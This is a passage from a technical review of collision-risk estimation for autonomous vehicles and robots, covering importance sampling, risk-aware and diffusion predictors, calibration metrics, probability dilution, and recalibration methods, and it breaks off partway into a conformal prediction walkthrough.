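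A bad proposal is worse than plain sampling. Suppose an engineer designs the proposal around a different danger, and it makes the car turn only 0.1% of the time. The chance of seeing no turn in 100 draws is 90%, and the estimate then misses almost all of plan A's risk. Each sampled turn has a weight of 50, so one collision in those 100 draws raises the estimate by 0.5, which is 25 times the true risk. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 245,000 draws, 50 times as many as plain sampling needs.

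Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that it takes roughly exp(D) draws to estimate a rare event's probability to the right order of magnitude, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the proposal and the forecast restricted to that event. For plan A, this is about 5 draws with the good proposal, 50 with plain sampling and 2,400 with the bad proposal. Reducing the error to 10% takes many more draws.

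The draws may not reveal the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging accuracy by the spread of the weighted samples. In the bad case, 90% of runs contain no turn, so all their weights are equal and the spread looks small. Another common check is the effective sample size, which estimates how many plain draws the weighted sample is worth. *Importance Sampling* (2015) relates it to the average squared weight, which here implies an effective size of 55% of the number of draws for the good proposal and 29% for the bad one. The bad proposal needs 500 times as many draws for plan A, far more than this modest difference suggests.

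The usual remedies limit the weights. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes truncation, which replaces any weight above a ceiling with the ceiling. Truncation underestimates collision risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. With a ceiling of 10 in the bad case, the average estimate for plan A falls from 0.0202 to 0.0042. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) shows that without truncation, the mean squared error is infinite in some problems because a few very rare draws have enormous weights.

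A defensive mixture is safer because it takes a fixed share of the draws from the original forecast. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10, and the estimate stays correct on average. In the bad case, this cuts the number of draws needed for a 10% error from 245,000 to about 41,500. The mixture limits the damage from a bad proposal, but it still needs eight times as many draws as plain sampling.

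*Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling, 2016) tests these ideas on a simulated aeroplane that follows a 13-second path past obstacles, with a collision probability of about 0.4%. The method finds the nine most likely ways to hit something, such as a wing strike at a particular moment, and builds one component of the proposal distribution around each. The original distribution serves as a tenth, defensive component. After each batch of 20 draws, the method adjusts how often it samples from each component.

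With 1,000 draws, the standard error was 0.043 percentage points, compared with 0.209 for plain sampling, which would need about 24 times as many draws to reach the same error. A version that did not adjust the shares had almost the same average error, 0.048 points, but in the run that Schmerling plots, it twice drew collisions with very large weights, which made the estimate jump. The adaptive version gave a usable estimate in about 2 seconds on a single processor thread, with fewer than 500 draws. Building the proposal alone took 0.28 seconds, nearly three 100 ms planning cycles, and a car would need a new proposal for each candidate plan.

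With a mixture forecast such as Trajectron++'s, a planner can get much of the benefit more simply by sampling the turn and the straight paths separately and combining the two collision rates with weights of 0.05 and 0.95. About 350 draws, two thirds of them turns, give a 10% error for plan A. This requires knowing which mode is dangerous, and it fails if an earlier step has removed the turn from the forecast.

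### Moving the work into training

Nishimura and colleagues make the predictor produce dangerous futures more often. They freeze an ordinary trained predictor that, like Trajectron++, has a hidden variable z, although here z is continuous. They then train a small added network to shift the distribution of z, given the neighbour's past, the ego vehicle's path and a risk level between 0 and 1. Level 0 stands for the ordinary average cost, 0.95 for the average over the worst 5% of outcomes, and 1 for the worst outcome.

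For each training example, the method draws many ordinary futures and computes the tail average R from them. It also draws futures from the shifted distribution q and takes their plain average cost, C. Training minimises

α · ρ(C − R) + β · KL(q ‖ p),

where p is the original distribution of z, and α and β set the strength of the two terms. The first term makes the plain average of the shifted futures equal the tail average of the original ones. The function ρ grows in proportion to an underestimate but only logarithmically with a large overestimate, so training prefers to err on the side of caution. The second term keeps the shifted futures as close as possible to the original forecast.

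Suppose a collision at the junction has a loss of 1 and any other outcome a loss of 0. Plan A's average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes is 0.0202/0.05 = 0.40, so the shifted predictor would have to produce a collision in 40% of its draws, which requires a turn in almost every draw. Estimating 0.40 to within 10% takes about 150 draws instead of 4,900. The planner does not weight the draws, so a single extreme weight cannot distort the result. However, 0.40 is not a collision probability, so the planner cannot compare it with a limit such as 1%.

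The main test used the simulated pedestrian and 500 episodes per setting. After training the predictor, Nishimura and colleagues slowed the pedestrian by 25%, which put the car in more danger than the predictor had been trained to forecast. The table gives the average cost of the chosen plans, based on time to collision; lower is better.

| Predictor | Planner minimises | Draws | Pedestrian | Cost |
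|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Average cost | 64 | As in training | 0.23 |
| Ordinary | Average cost | 64 | 25% slower | 0.44 |
| Ordinary | Tail average | 64 | 25% slower | 0.37 |
| RAP | Average cost | 64 | 25% slower | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | Tail average | 1 | 25% slower | 0.46 |
| RAP | Average cost | 1 | 25% slower | 0.34 |

RAP has a clear advantage with one draw over a planner that computes the tail average itself from an ordinary predictor's samples, but with 64 draws the advantage is small and the confidence intervals overlap. The tail average of a single future is the cost of that future, so one ordinary sample doesn't let the planner account for worse outcomes. RAP's cost is 0.34 with either 1 or 64 draws, which recovers only about half of the loss caused by the slower pedestrian.

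On the Waymo data, Nishimura and colleagues compared the average cost of four RAP draws with a tail average computed from many ordinary draws. For risk levels up to 0.95, the average signed error was at most 0.03 because overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled across scenes. The average absolute error was much larger, rising from 0.12 at level 0 to 0.43 at level 0.95. The absolute error matters more for planning, because a planner needs an accurate estimate for the scene it is in.

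At level 1, RAP underestimated the risk by 0.22 on average, and its forecasts collapsed onto one high-cost mode. Nishimura and colleagues conclude that RAP may be inadequate for extremely unlikely catastrophic events, where plain sampling is also weakest.

The Waymo test also left out the ego vehicle's planned path, because the recorded path would have revealed what happened next. The network therefore had to infer where the ego vehicle was going. In one scene, it shifted the neighbour's forecasts towards a path that would have been dangerous only if the ego vehicle had gone straight, which it did not. This matters for planning because different futures are dangerous for each candidate plan. Including the plan as an input, as in the pedestrian test, addresses this, but the network may then have to produce new draws for each candidate.

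### Sharing samples on a graphics processor

Graphics processors make large samples practical if the candidate plans can share them. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for a small robot that compares 400 candidate plans over 20 time steps, so it needs 8,000 collision probabilities per cycle. At each time step, the planner scatters 20,000 random points over the area that the candidates cover and calculates the forecast's probability density once at each point. For each candidate, it then averages the density over the points within collision distance and multiplies that average by the area within that distance.

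These points are positions on the ground, not futures drawn from the predictor. A turn with a probability of 0.05 therefore always contributes to the density with that weight, whereas a random sample of futures could miss it. The remaining error depends on how densely the points cover each collision region. Trevisan and colleagues found that the method wrongly estimated a collision probability to be below the limit less than 2% of the time.

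On a laptop, a cycle took 97 ms with four pedestrians, 114 ms with twelve, and 119 ms with eight pedestrians that had several modes each. These times were short enough for a robot that replans five times a second. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) ran a similar calculation 20 times a second in simulation, with 20,000 points at each of 40 time steps. They used a faster implementation and a powerful desktop graphics card.

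Both studies involved slow robots among pedestrians, and the faster robot looked only 2 seconds ahead, compared with 3 to 8 seconds for a car. Both methods give a separate probability for each time step, so the planner still has to combine them. The method of Trevisan and colleagues also combines the risk from several pedestrians by multiplying probability densities as if they were probabilities, so the result depends on the unit of length where two pedestrians' predicted distributions overlap.

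### Predictors whose draws are expensive

Sharing points in this way requires a density that the planner can evaluate at any position. Diffusion models, an increasingly common type of predictor, usually provide only samples. They turn random noise into a path over many steps, each requiring a pass through the network. According to *ConsistencyPlanner* (2026), the hundreds of steps severely limit their use in real-time driving.

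Most methods for speeding up diffusion models use fewer denoising steps. *Diffusion^2* (2025), a pedestrian predictor, took 412 ms with all its steps and 75 ms with DDIM, a shortcut that skips most of them. The planner in *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) uses 15 steps instead of 1,000. On an in-car computer, those 15 steps still took 66.5 ms of the 93 ms total.

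Another remedy is to start from the previous cycle's result instead of from noise. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Generative In-Context Meta-Learning of Robot Dynamics* (2026) reports that this cut the time to about 40 ms, with five steps, for a model that predicts a robot's motion. This could be risky in traffic, because if the previous draws did not include the turn, draws that start from them may not include it either.

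Processing the scene once and reusing the result for every denoising step also saves time. In *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026), scene processing takes 27.5 ms and each denoising step takes 2.3 ms. Processing the scene once and running 11 denoising steps takes about 53 ms, within the planner's 100 ms cycle. Repeating the scene processing at every step takes more than 119 ms even at the fastest setting.

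That time covers one run of the denoising sequence, which produces one draw, and a risk estimate needs many. At 25 ms per draw, the 4,900 draws for plan A would take about two minutes one at a time. A graphics processor can produce many at once, which would shorten this considerably. *Amortizing Trajectory Diffusion with Keyed Drift Fields* (2026) moves the repeated denoising into training, so a single step produces a path. The method generates plans for the robot itself, not forecasts of its neighbours. A predictor built the same way, at 2.3 ms per step, would still need about 11 seconds for 4,900 draws in sequence.

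## Checking whether predicted risk matches outcomes

Drawing more samples brings a risk estimate closer to the collision probability that the forecast implies, but it doesn't correct errors in the forecast. Engineers look for those errors by comparing predicted probabilities with outcomes in recorded or simulated traffic. This works well for common events such as turns, but collisions are so rare that most checks test the parts of the forecast used to calculate the risk, not the risk itself.

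### Weights, spread and risk can fail separately

A collision risk estimate depends on the mode probabilities, the spread of predicted positions within each mode, and the calculation that combines them. Each needs its own check because one can be right while another is wrong.

Suppose the oncoming car's 0.05 probability of turning at the junction is correct, but the predicted spread of positions around the turn is too wide. In the earlier crossing case, a standard deviation of 2 metres gave a collision probability of 0.20 at one instant. If the real errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre, the correct figure is 0.07. Checking the mode probabilities would not reveal this error.

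Correct weights and clouds can still lead to a wrong risk, for example when the planner treats successive time steps as independent.

Errors can also cancel for one plan but not for another. If a predictor gives the turn a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.05, and gives plan A (keep speed) a 0.2 chance of collision during the turn instead of 0.4, the estimated risk for plan A is still about 0.02. But if the predicted chance of collision during the turn is correct for plan B (ease off), the estimated risk for plan B is 0.0022, nearly twice the true value.

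### Checking the mode probabilities

The usual check is a reliability curve. Engineers group forecasts by predicted probability, for example all those between 0.2 and 0.3, and plot how often the event happened against the average prediction in each group. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means the event happened more often than predicted.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. For N forecasts in B groups, it is

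ECE = (n₁/N)·|o₁ − p₁| + … + (n_B/N)·|o_B − p_B|,

where n_b is the number of forecasts in group b, o_b the observed frequency and p_b the average predicted probability.

This average can be small even when the error is large in part of the range. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) used recordings of motorway traffic to predict whether a driver would change lanes within a few seconds. The better of their two models had an ECE of 0.056 before any correction. Yet when it predicted a lane change with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, drivers changed lanes much more often than predicted.

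A predictor can also have a low ECE without distinguishing drivers who are likely to turn from those who are not. Suppose 10% of oncoming cars are signalling and turn with probability 0.41, while the rest turn with probability 0.01, so 5% turn overall. A predictor that gives every car a turn probability of 0.05 has an ECE of zero, but for a signalling car it puts the risk of plan A at 0.02 when the true risk is 0.16.

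Calibration also depends on the mix of cases in the data. Kılınç and colleagues trained on equal numbers of lane-keeping and lane-change cases. If 5% of drivers on a road change lanes, a probability of 0.3 that is calibrated on such a sample corresponds to about 0.02 on that road. The same problem affects predictors tested on datasets that deliberately include extra turns and merges.

### Brier score and log loss

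The Brier score and the log loss measure both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. If p_i is the predicted probability of an event and y_i is 1 when it happened and 0 when it did not, then

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p_i − y_i)²,

log loss = −(1/N) · Σ [y_i·log p_i + (1 − y_i)·log(1 − p_i)].

Lower is better for both. They are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probability. The log loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) for an event that either happens or does not.

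The table shows how the measures respond to errors in the turn probability when 5% of the cars really turn.

| Predicted turn probability | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Estimated risk of plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (correct) | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.199 | 0.0202 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0500 | 0.215 | 0.0402 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0491 | 0.240 | 0.0042 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0500 | Infinite | 0.0002 |

Leaving out the turn gives the same ECE and Brier score as doubling its probability, although the two errors have opposite effects on the planner. The Brier score also changes very little across the table, while the estimated risk varies by a factor of 200. Log loss is much more sensitive to probabilities near zero, but a few confident mistakes can dominate its average, so the result may depend on the smallest probability the software allows.

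### Checking the spread

Engineers check predicted position distributions by counting how many true positions fall inside, for example, their 95% regions. For a Gaussian mixture, this can be the region of highest density, which may consist of a separate patch around each mode.

*DD-MDN* (Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on pedestrian forecasts and found that predictors developed mainly for accuracy tended to be overconfident. On the ETH/UCY recordings, the best of 20 predicted paths had an average error of 0.21 metres for SingularTrajectory, a leading predictor, and 0.19 metres for the paper's own model. On a reliability score where 100% means perfect calibration, SingularTrajectory reached 85.9% and the paper's model 91.8%. For predictors that provide only samples, a smooth density was estimated from 10,000 draws. Smoothing widens a distribution slightly, so it may have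 hidden some of the overconfidence.

The normalised squared-error test, known as NEES, applies to a single Gaussian. With true position y, predicted centre μ and covariance Σ, it computes

ε = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

For a calibrated forecast of a position on the ground, ε averages 2 and exceeds 5.99 in 5% of cases. An average above 2 is a sign of overconfidence, and an average below 2 is a sign of underconfidence. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres in each direction but the forecast gives 1 metre, ε averages 8.

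The average of ε can be correct even when the predicted distributions are wrong. For example, if ε averages 1 in quiet traffic and 3 at junctions, and the two are equally common in the data, the overall average is 2, the correct value. Comparing the whole distribution of ε with the theoretical one, separately for each type of scene, would reveal the error. If a forecast has several modes, the tester also has to choose which mode's centre to measure from, and choosing the closest one makes the forecast look better than it is.

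The NLL measures the accuracy of the centre and the spread together. For a single Gaussian, it equals ε/2 + ½ log det Σ, apart from a constant. The first term penalises clouds that are too narrow for the errors, and the second penalises wide clouds. If the true standard deviation is 1 metre in each direction, a cloud half as wide raises the average NLL by 1.6, and a cloud twice as wide raises it by 0.6.

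The NLL combines errors in probability and position, so an improvement in one can offset a loss in the other. Lowering the turn probability from the correct 0.05 to 0.01 raises the average NLL by 0.04. Shrinking both the position errors and the predicted clouds by 2% in each direction lowers it by the same amount. A predictor with both changes could therefore have the same NLL but underestimate the risk of plan A by a factor of five.

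### Why small risks resist checking

If a planner estimates the collision risk of certain plans at 1 in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 comparable cases to expect three collisions. Even if the estimate is exactly right, they would have a 5% chance of seeing none, and seeing six would not be surprising. If the true risk were twice as high, they would see six on average, so one test of this size could easily fail to distinguish the two risks. Measuring the risk with an error of about 10% requires roughly 100 collisions, or a million cases at the estimated rate.

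The cases must also be independent. A planner that replans ten times a second produces 80 risk estimates during an eight-second scene, but nearly all of them describe the same encounter. The 30,000 cases must be separate encounters, and nuScenes has only 1,000 scenes.

Recorded traffic contains very few collisions because drivers usually avoid them. Researchers can instead place a hypothetical ego path in the recording and check whether it overlaps a neighbour's recorded path. The recorded neighbour cannot brake or swerve in response, so this method also counts collisions that a real driver would have prevented.

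Satellite operators also have difficulty checking predicted risk against outcomes. They calculate the probability that two objects with uncertain positions will collide, and commonly move a satellite when that probability reaches 1 in 10,000. Hejduk, Snow and Newman write in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* that collisions are so rare that NASA's safety recommendations have to rely more on studies and simulations than on field data.

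Engineers can check the probabilities of the common events that go into a risk estimate, such as a neighbour turning, much more easily than the risk itself. About 1,900 independent encounters are enough to estimate a turn probability of 0.05 to within 10%. This check does not test how the planner calculates collision risk from those probabilities, so it would miss any error in combining time steps and neighbours.

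### Probability dilution

A more uncertain forecast might seem certain to produce a higher risk, and so a more careful planner. It can do the opposite. Suppose a neighbour's predicted position is 4 metres from the ego vehicle along one axis, and the two touch if the true distance is less than 2 metres. If the standard deviation is σ, the collision probability is

P = Φ(−2/σ) − Φ(−6/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

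| Spread (σ) | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.023 |
| 4 m | 0.24 |
| 20 m | 0.08 |
| 40 m | 0.04 |

The collision probability peaks at a spread of about 3.8 metres. Below that, widening the predicted distribution moves more of it into the collision region. Above that, the region is already close to the dense middle of the distribution, so widening mostly lowers the density there and the probability falls. Satellite operators call this probability dilution. The probability falls faster in two dimensions, where doubling a very large spread in both directions cuts it to about a quarter.

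An underconfident forecast can therefore make the planner overestimate or underestimate collision risk. If the real spread is 1 metre and the forecast gives 4 metres, the planner overestimates the risk by a factor of ten. If the real spread is 4 metres and the forecast gives 20 metres, the planner underestimates the risk by a factor of three.

Spreads of 20 or 40 metres are extreme for a car a few seconds ahead, but a much smaller spread can keep a rare mode's risk below a planner's threshold. Suppose the turning car at the junction has a mode probability of 0.05, and the planner rejects plans with a risk above 1% at any instant. The car hits the ego vehicle if its centre lies in a 7-metre-wide square centred on the ego vehicle. Once the standard deviation of the car's position exceeds 5.9 metres in each direction, the turn contributes less than 1% risk at any instant, even if the ego vehicle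 is exactly where the forecast puts the turning car.

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that dilution, the drop in calculated risk as the spread widens, is misleading when the spread reflects poor knowledge. If a faulty thruster pushed a satellite in a random direction, more variation in the push would make a collision less likely. Poorer tracking data lowers the calculated risk without changing the satellite's path. When the spread is ten times the combined size of two objects, the calculated probability of a miss is always at least 99.5%, even if they are on a collision course.

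Lowering the risk limit catches more collisions, but even a low limit misses them when the objects' positions are uncertain enough. Balch and colleagues calculated that a NASA limit of 4.4 in 10,000 would flag 91% of direct hits when the spread in position is ten times the objects' combined radius, 65% at twenty times and none beyond about 34 times. They recommend acting when the objects' uncertainty ellipses overlap, because a larger spread then makes a warning more likely.

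Hejduk and colleagues agree that a low, diluted probability does not establish safety. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but nobody has checked. They still conclude that operators should treat diluted probabilities like any others when deciding whether to move a satellite, because every manoeuvre has drawbacks and risks and should require positive evidence of danger. That argument is weaker for a car at a junction, where easing off has little downside and the car may not get a better view of its neighbour in time to brake.

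Drivers' decisions also vary from one encounter to the next, unlike the path of a single satellite. If a wide forecast is calibrated, its low collision probability is correct on average over many similar encounters. But the driver ahead may have already decided to turn, and a predictor that detected the turn signal would give a much higher risk.

### A simulated robot among pedestrians

Serfling and colleagues tested how miscalibration affects a planner by simulating a small robot that drives 36 metres along a corridor full of pedestrians. They deliberately made the spread of the pedestrian forecasts and the robot's uncertainty about its own position too small or too large. They ran each setting at least 100 times at three crowd densities. They compared outcomes with the planner's predicted risk for the next step, 0.05 seconds ahead.

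The table gives the results for the densest crowd. Success means reaching the goal area, and the contact rate is the share of time steps in which the robot was touching a pedestrian.

| Pedestrian forecast | Own position | Success | Contact rate | Average predicted risk | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Too narrow | 88% | 4.8% | 0.09% | 0.047 | 1.04 |
| Too narrow | Too wide | 47% | 5.3% | 0.04% | 0.053 | 1.16 |
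| Too wide | Too narrow | 95% | 4.1% | 1.59% | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| Too wide | Too wide | 67% | 4.8% | 0.76% | 0.045 | 0.20 |

The robot succeeded most often, in 95% of runs, when only the pedestrian forecasts were too wide, but it was slow, averaging 0.72 m/s. When its own position uncertainty was also too wide, success fell to 67%. The average predicted risk halved, the robot sped up to 0.80 m/s, and the contact rate rose. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution.

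Predicted risk fell while contact increased, which fits that explanation. The drop in success is weaker evidence for it. The researchers widened the position uncertainty by raising the noise settings of the robot's localisation software, which may also have made its position estimates worse. In a corridor without landmarks, a robot that misjudges its position could miss the goal for reasons unrelated to pedestrians.

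Observed contact exceeded the average predicted risk in all twelve combinations of crowd density and setting, including those with forecasts that were too wide, by factors ranging from 1.8 to more than 100. This may be partly because the planner and the test define a collision differently. The planner's formulas require the pedestrian's centre to be inside a square 0.8 metres wide around the robot, but the test counts a contact whenever the two centres are within 0.8 metres of each other, which is a circle with about three times the square's area. The predicted risk can therefore be too low even when both inputs are too wide.

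The worst errors barely affected the Brier score. With both inputs too narrow, it was 0.047, nearly the same as the 0.046 that a planner would have scored by predicting a risk of 4.8% at every step. The log loss was 1.04, whereas the constant prediction would have scored about 0.19. A log loss of 1.04 means the predicted risk was typically below one in a billion when the robot was touching someone.

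These results come from a simulation in which each pedestrian forecast had a single mode, so they do not test whether a planner estimates the probability of a turn correctly. The comparison also covers only the next time step, whereas a car needs reliable risk estimates several seconds ahead.

### Good mode probabilities, missed collisions

In *CoSel*, Li, Que and colleagues (2026) checked both the mode probabilities and the final risk of a system that can supplement a car's own sensors with detections from roadside units and other vehicles. Its predictor gives each road user six possible paths over four seconds, each with a probability. The researchers tested it on 5,962 moments from 22 simulated routes. For each moment, they compared the predicted risk of 15 hypothetical constant-speed paths for the ego vehicle with whether each path would have hit a road user in the recorded simulation.

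| Detections used | ECE of mode probabilities | Calibration error of path risk | Zero-risk paths that hit something |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own | 0.013 | 0.074 | 7.1% |
| Own and roadside | 0.008 | 0.073 | 2.9% |
| All sources, including other vehicles' plans | 0.009 | 0.079 | 2.4% |

The mode probabilities were calibrated to within about 0.01. However, with the car's own detections, 7.1% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero hit something. A limit on collision probability cannot exclude these paths, because a predicted risk of zero is within any limit.

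The calculation can assign zero risk to a path that ends in a collision, for two reasons. A road user that no sensor detects adds nothing to the risk, which probably explains why the share of zero-risk paths that hit something fell to 2.9% with roadside detections. The system also checks only whether the ego vehicle overlaps one of the six predicted paths, with no spread of probability around each path. Four seconds ahead, even the closest of the six was off by 2 metres on average, so another road user could pass between the predicted paths and hit the ego vehicle. When Li and colleagues replaced the learned paths with constant-velocity forecasts, the share rose from 2.8% to 8.9%.

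At higher risks, the predictions were instead too high. With detections from both the car and the roadside, paths with a predicted risk of 0.35 led to a collision 24% of the time, and those with 0.75 did so 57% of the time. The average calibration error hardly changed between the rows of the table, although the share of missed collisions fell by about two thirds. A planner's designers therefore need to check the lowest-risk group separately, because the car will usually follow paths from that group.

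The 7.1% figure is not a crash rate for the system, because the hypothetical paths were not the planner's own choices and the simulated traffic could not react to them. The planner's real plans might collide less often, because they slow down for hazards. But choosing the plan with the lowest predicted risk favours plans whose risk is underestimated, as it does when risk is estimated from small samples, and a test on constant-speed paths does not measure that effect.

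## Correcting miscalibrated forecasts

When a predictor's probabilities do not match outcomes, engineers can rescale its output, retrain it with a different loss, or measure how much each scene differs from its training data. They can also apply conformal prediction, which uses the predictor's past errors to draw a region around each forecast that contains the actual trajectory with a chosen frequency. Rescaling takes the least effort. Only conformal prediction provides a guarantee, but it is an average over all scenes, so it can hold even if the region misses every car that turns across the ego lane.

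### Rescaling weights and clouds

Temperature scaling corrects mode probabilities that are too extreme or too even. It replaces each weight w_k with

w_k^(1/T) / [w₁^(1/T) + … + w_K^(1/T)].

In temperature scaling, a temperature T above 1 brings the mode weights closer together, and a T below 1 moves them apart. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on recordings the predictor did not train on. Scaling does not change the ranking of the modes, so the most likely path stays the same. Kılınç and colleagues cite a driving predictor whose expected calibration error fell from 0.043 to 0.038 with temperature scaling, with no loss of accuracy.

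At the junction, a temperature of 2 raises the probability of the turn from 0.05 to 0.19, and the risk of plan A (keep speed) from 0.020 to 0.075. But the result depends on how the predictor divides manoeuvres into modes. If it splits going straight into three modes with weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, the same temperature raises the probability of the turn only to 0.12 and the risk to 0.048. Adding up the weights of each manoeuvre's modes before scaling avoids this.

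The equivalent for the clouds multiplies every covariance Σ by a factor s². If ε is the normalised squared error, which averages 2 for a calibrated forecast, the average NLL is

(average ε)/(2s²) + log s²,

apart from a constant. It is lowest when s² is half the average ε. If ε averages 8, the best factor is 4, which doubles the standard deviation in each direction.

A single factor corrects only the average error. In the earlier example, where ε averages 1 in quiet traffic and 3 at junctions, the best factor is 1, so the clouds stay too wide in quiet traffic and too narrow at junctions. No temperature can separate signalling cars from the rest if the predictor gives both the same probability of turning. Scaling also cannot restore a missing mode, because a weight of zero stays zero.

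### A separate factor for each forecast

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CCTR*, replace the single factor with one that depends on the scene. They tested four predictors on 10,000 Argoverse scenarios and found that calibration error generally grew with a vehicle's speed, its acceleration and the forecast horizon, and shrank with the number of cars nearby. Most forecasts were too narrow, but about 14% were too wide, and a single factor that widened every forecast would have made those worse.

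During training, the method adds a loss term that pushes each predicted variance towards the squared error of that forecast. After training, a small network takes the vehicle's motion, its distance to other cars and an image of the map, and outputs a separate scaling factor for each forecast. About 13% of these factors narrow the predicted spread.

The table shows the results with ED-LSTM, the simplest of their predictors. The last two columns give the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, for a planner that searches randomly sampled paths and for a learned planner. Ensemble temperature scaling mixes the original, temperature-scaled and uniform outputs.

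| Correction | Calibration error | Sampling planner | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 8.63 | 3.47 |
| One temperature | 0.154 | 6.73 | 2.70 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.149 | 5.55 | 2.31 |
| CCTR | 0.134 | 4.60 | 2.15 |

The calibration error in this table is hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues count a true position as below level p only if it is below the p-quantile in both x and y. If the errors in x and y are independent, that happens with probability p² even for a perfect forecast. The average gap between p and p² is 1/6, so a perfect forecast could score 0.167, which is worse than every row in the table. The definition also makes forecasts look overconfident when they are not.

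Better evidence comes from sorting the forecasts into ten groups by predicted variance. Before correction, predicted variance had almost no correlation with actual error across the groups (−0.01). With CCTR the correlation was 0.95, so high variance had become a sign of an unreliable forecast. The planning results are also encouraging, but they measure similarity to a human driver, not collisions.

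### Training for calibration

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) change the training loss in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*. They argue that training with negative log-likelihood (NLL) can produce Gaussians that are too narrow or too wide, because it may be easier for a network to move its predicted means closer to the true positions than to learn a meaningful spread.

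However, NLL is lowest at the correct spread, as the formula for s² shows. A likelier cause of overconfidence is that a network fits its training recordings more closely than new ones, so the distributions it predicts are too narrow for new scenes. Hetzel and colleagues' pedestrian predictor, a Gaussian mixture trained on likelihood alone, was well calibrated. A special loss may therefore help most when data is scarce, as it is for the pedestrian recordings that both studies used.

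The new loss uses the whole distribution of ε. If a forecast with a single Gaussian is calibrated, the share of cases with ε below any value c is 1 − exp(−c/2). The loss penalises the average gap between this curve and the one the network produces. A second term penalises the distance between the predicted centre and the true position.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues measure calibration by comparing the share of true positions inside each of 100 confidence regions with the share that region should contain. For Social-LSTM, an established pedestrian predictor, the average gap over four locations fell from 0.120 to 0.070. An earlier loss that penalised ε directly raised the gap to 0.248. A network can lower ε by widening its predicted distributions, and with that loss the region that should contain 39% of positions contained 74%.

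A planner then used the forecasts to steer a simulated robot through 268 scenarios taken from the recordings. Testing four predictors at four locations gave 16 comparisons between the old and new loss. The robot reached its goal more often with the new loss in ten of them, less often in five and equally often in one. Averaged over the 16, success rose from 83% to 86% and collisions fell from 15% to 13%. With the new loss, the robot took about 11% more time and followed paths about 4% longer.

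Better calibration did not always help. At a hotel entrance, the calibration gap shrank for all four predictors, but the robot's success rate fell with three of them. At another location, the success rate with the newest predictor rose from 80% to 91%, although its average position error nearly tripled, from 1.14 to 3.25 metres. The robot also took twice as long, so much of the gain may have come from detours around widely spread predictions.

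Calibration also transferred poorly to new locations. With the new loss, the newest predictor had an average gap of 0.056 when trained and tested at the same location. At new locations, the gap was 0.152 with the new loss and 0.196 with the old one. The method assumes one Gaussian per pedestrian, so it does not correct the probability of a turn.

### Estimating what the model does not know

A predictor can be calibrated on ordinary traffic and still be wrong in a scene unlike any in its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via a Single Inference from a Single Model* (Suk and Kim, 2025) describes three ways to detect such scenes. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately and measures how much their forecasts disagree. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off. A single-pass method records where the training examples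 lie in the network's internal features and flags an input that falls far from them.

Suk and Kim compared the three on simulated traffic. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Method | Time per forecast | Speed forecasts | Heading forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 16 runs | 735 ms | 49% | 55% |
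| Ensemble of 8 networks | 111 ms | 98% | 97% |
| Single pass | 34 ms | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The ensemble's score for speed forecasts fell to 76% with only four networks, so small ensembles may miss many unfamiliar scenes. Both methods would probably work less well on real roads than the near-perfect scores in simulation suggest, because unfamiliar scenes there may differ from the training data in subtler ways.

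Detecting an unfamiliar scene does not improve the forecast for it. Suppose five networks give the oncoming car turn probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10. Averaging plan A's risk over the five gives 0.0202, the same as a single network that predicts their average of 0.05. The networks' disagreement affects the choice of plan only if the planner uses the range of risks, from 0.0042 to 0.0402, for example by planning for the highest. In the planning test of Cao and colleagues, the paths planned with an ensemble and with Monte Carlo dropout were 4.01 and 3.84 from the human path, no better than the 3.47 with uncorrected forecasts.

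These methods also miss the most common form of the danger at the junction, an oncoming car that turns one time in twenty. Such a car is familiar because all five networks may have been trained on thousands like it. They may therefore agree on a turn probability of 0.05, even though the car may still turn.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction treats the predictor as a black box and uses only the size of its past errors. Suppose an engineer wants a region that has a 90% chance of containing an oncoming car's position three seconds ahead, and has 19 recorded encounters that the predictor did not train on.

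1. Compute a score for each encounter. Here it is the distance between the most likely predicted position and the true one.
2. Sort the scores. Suppose 18 cars went straight, with errors from 0.3 to 3.4 metres, and one turned and ended up 12.7 metres from the prediction.
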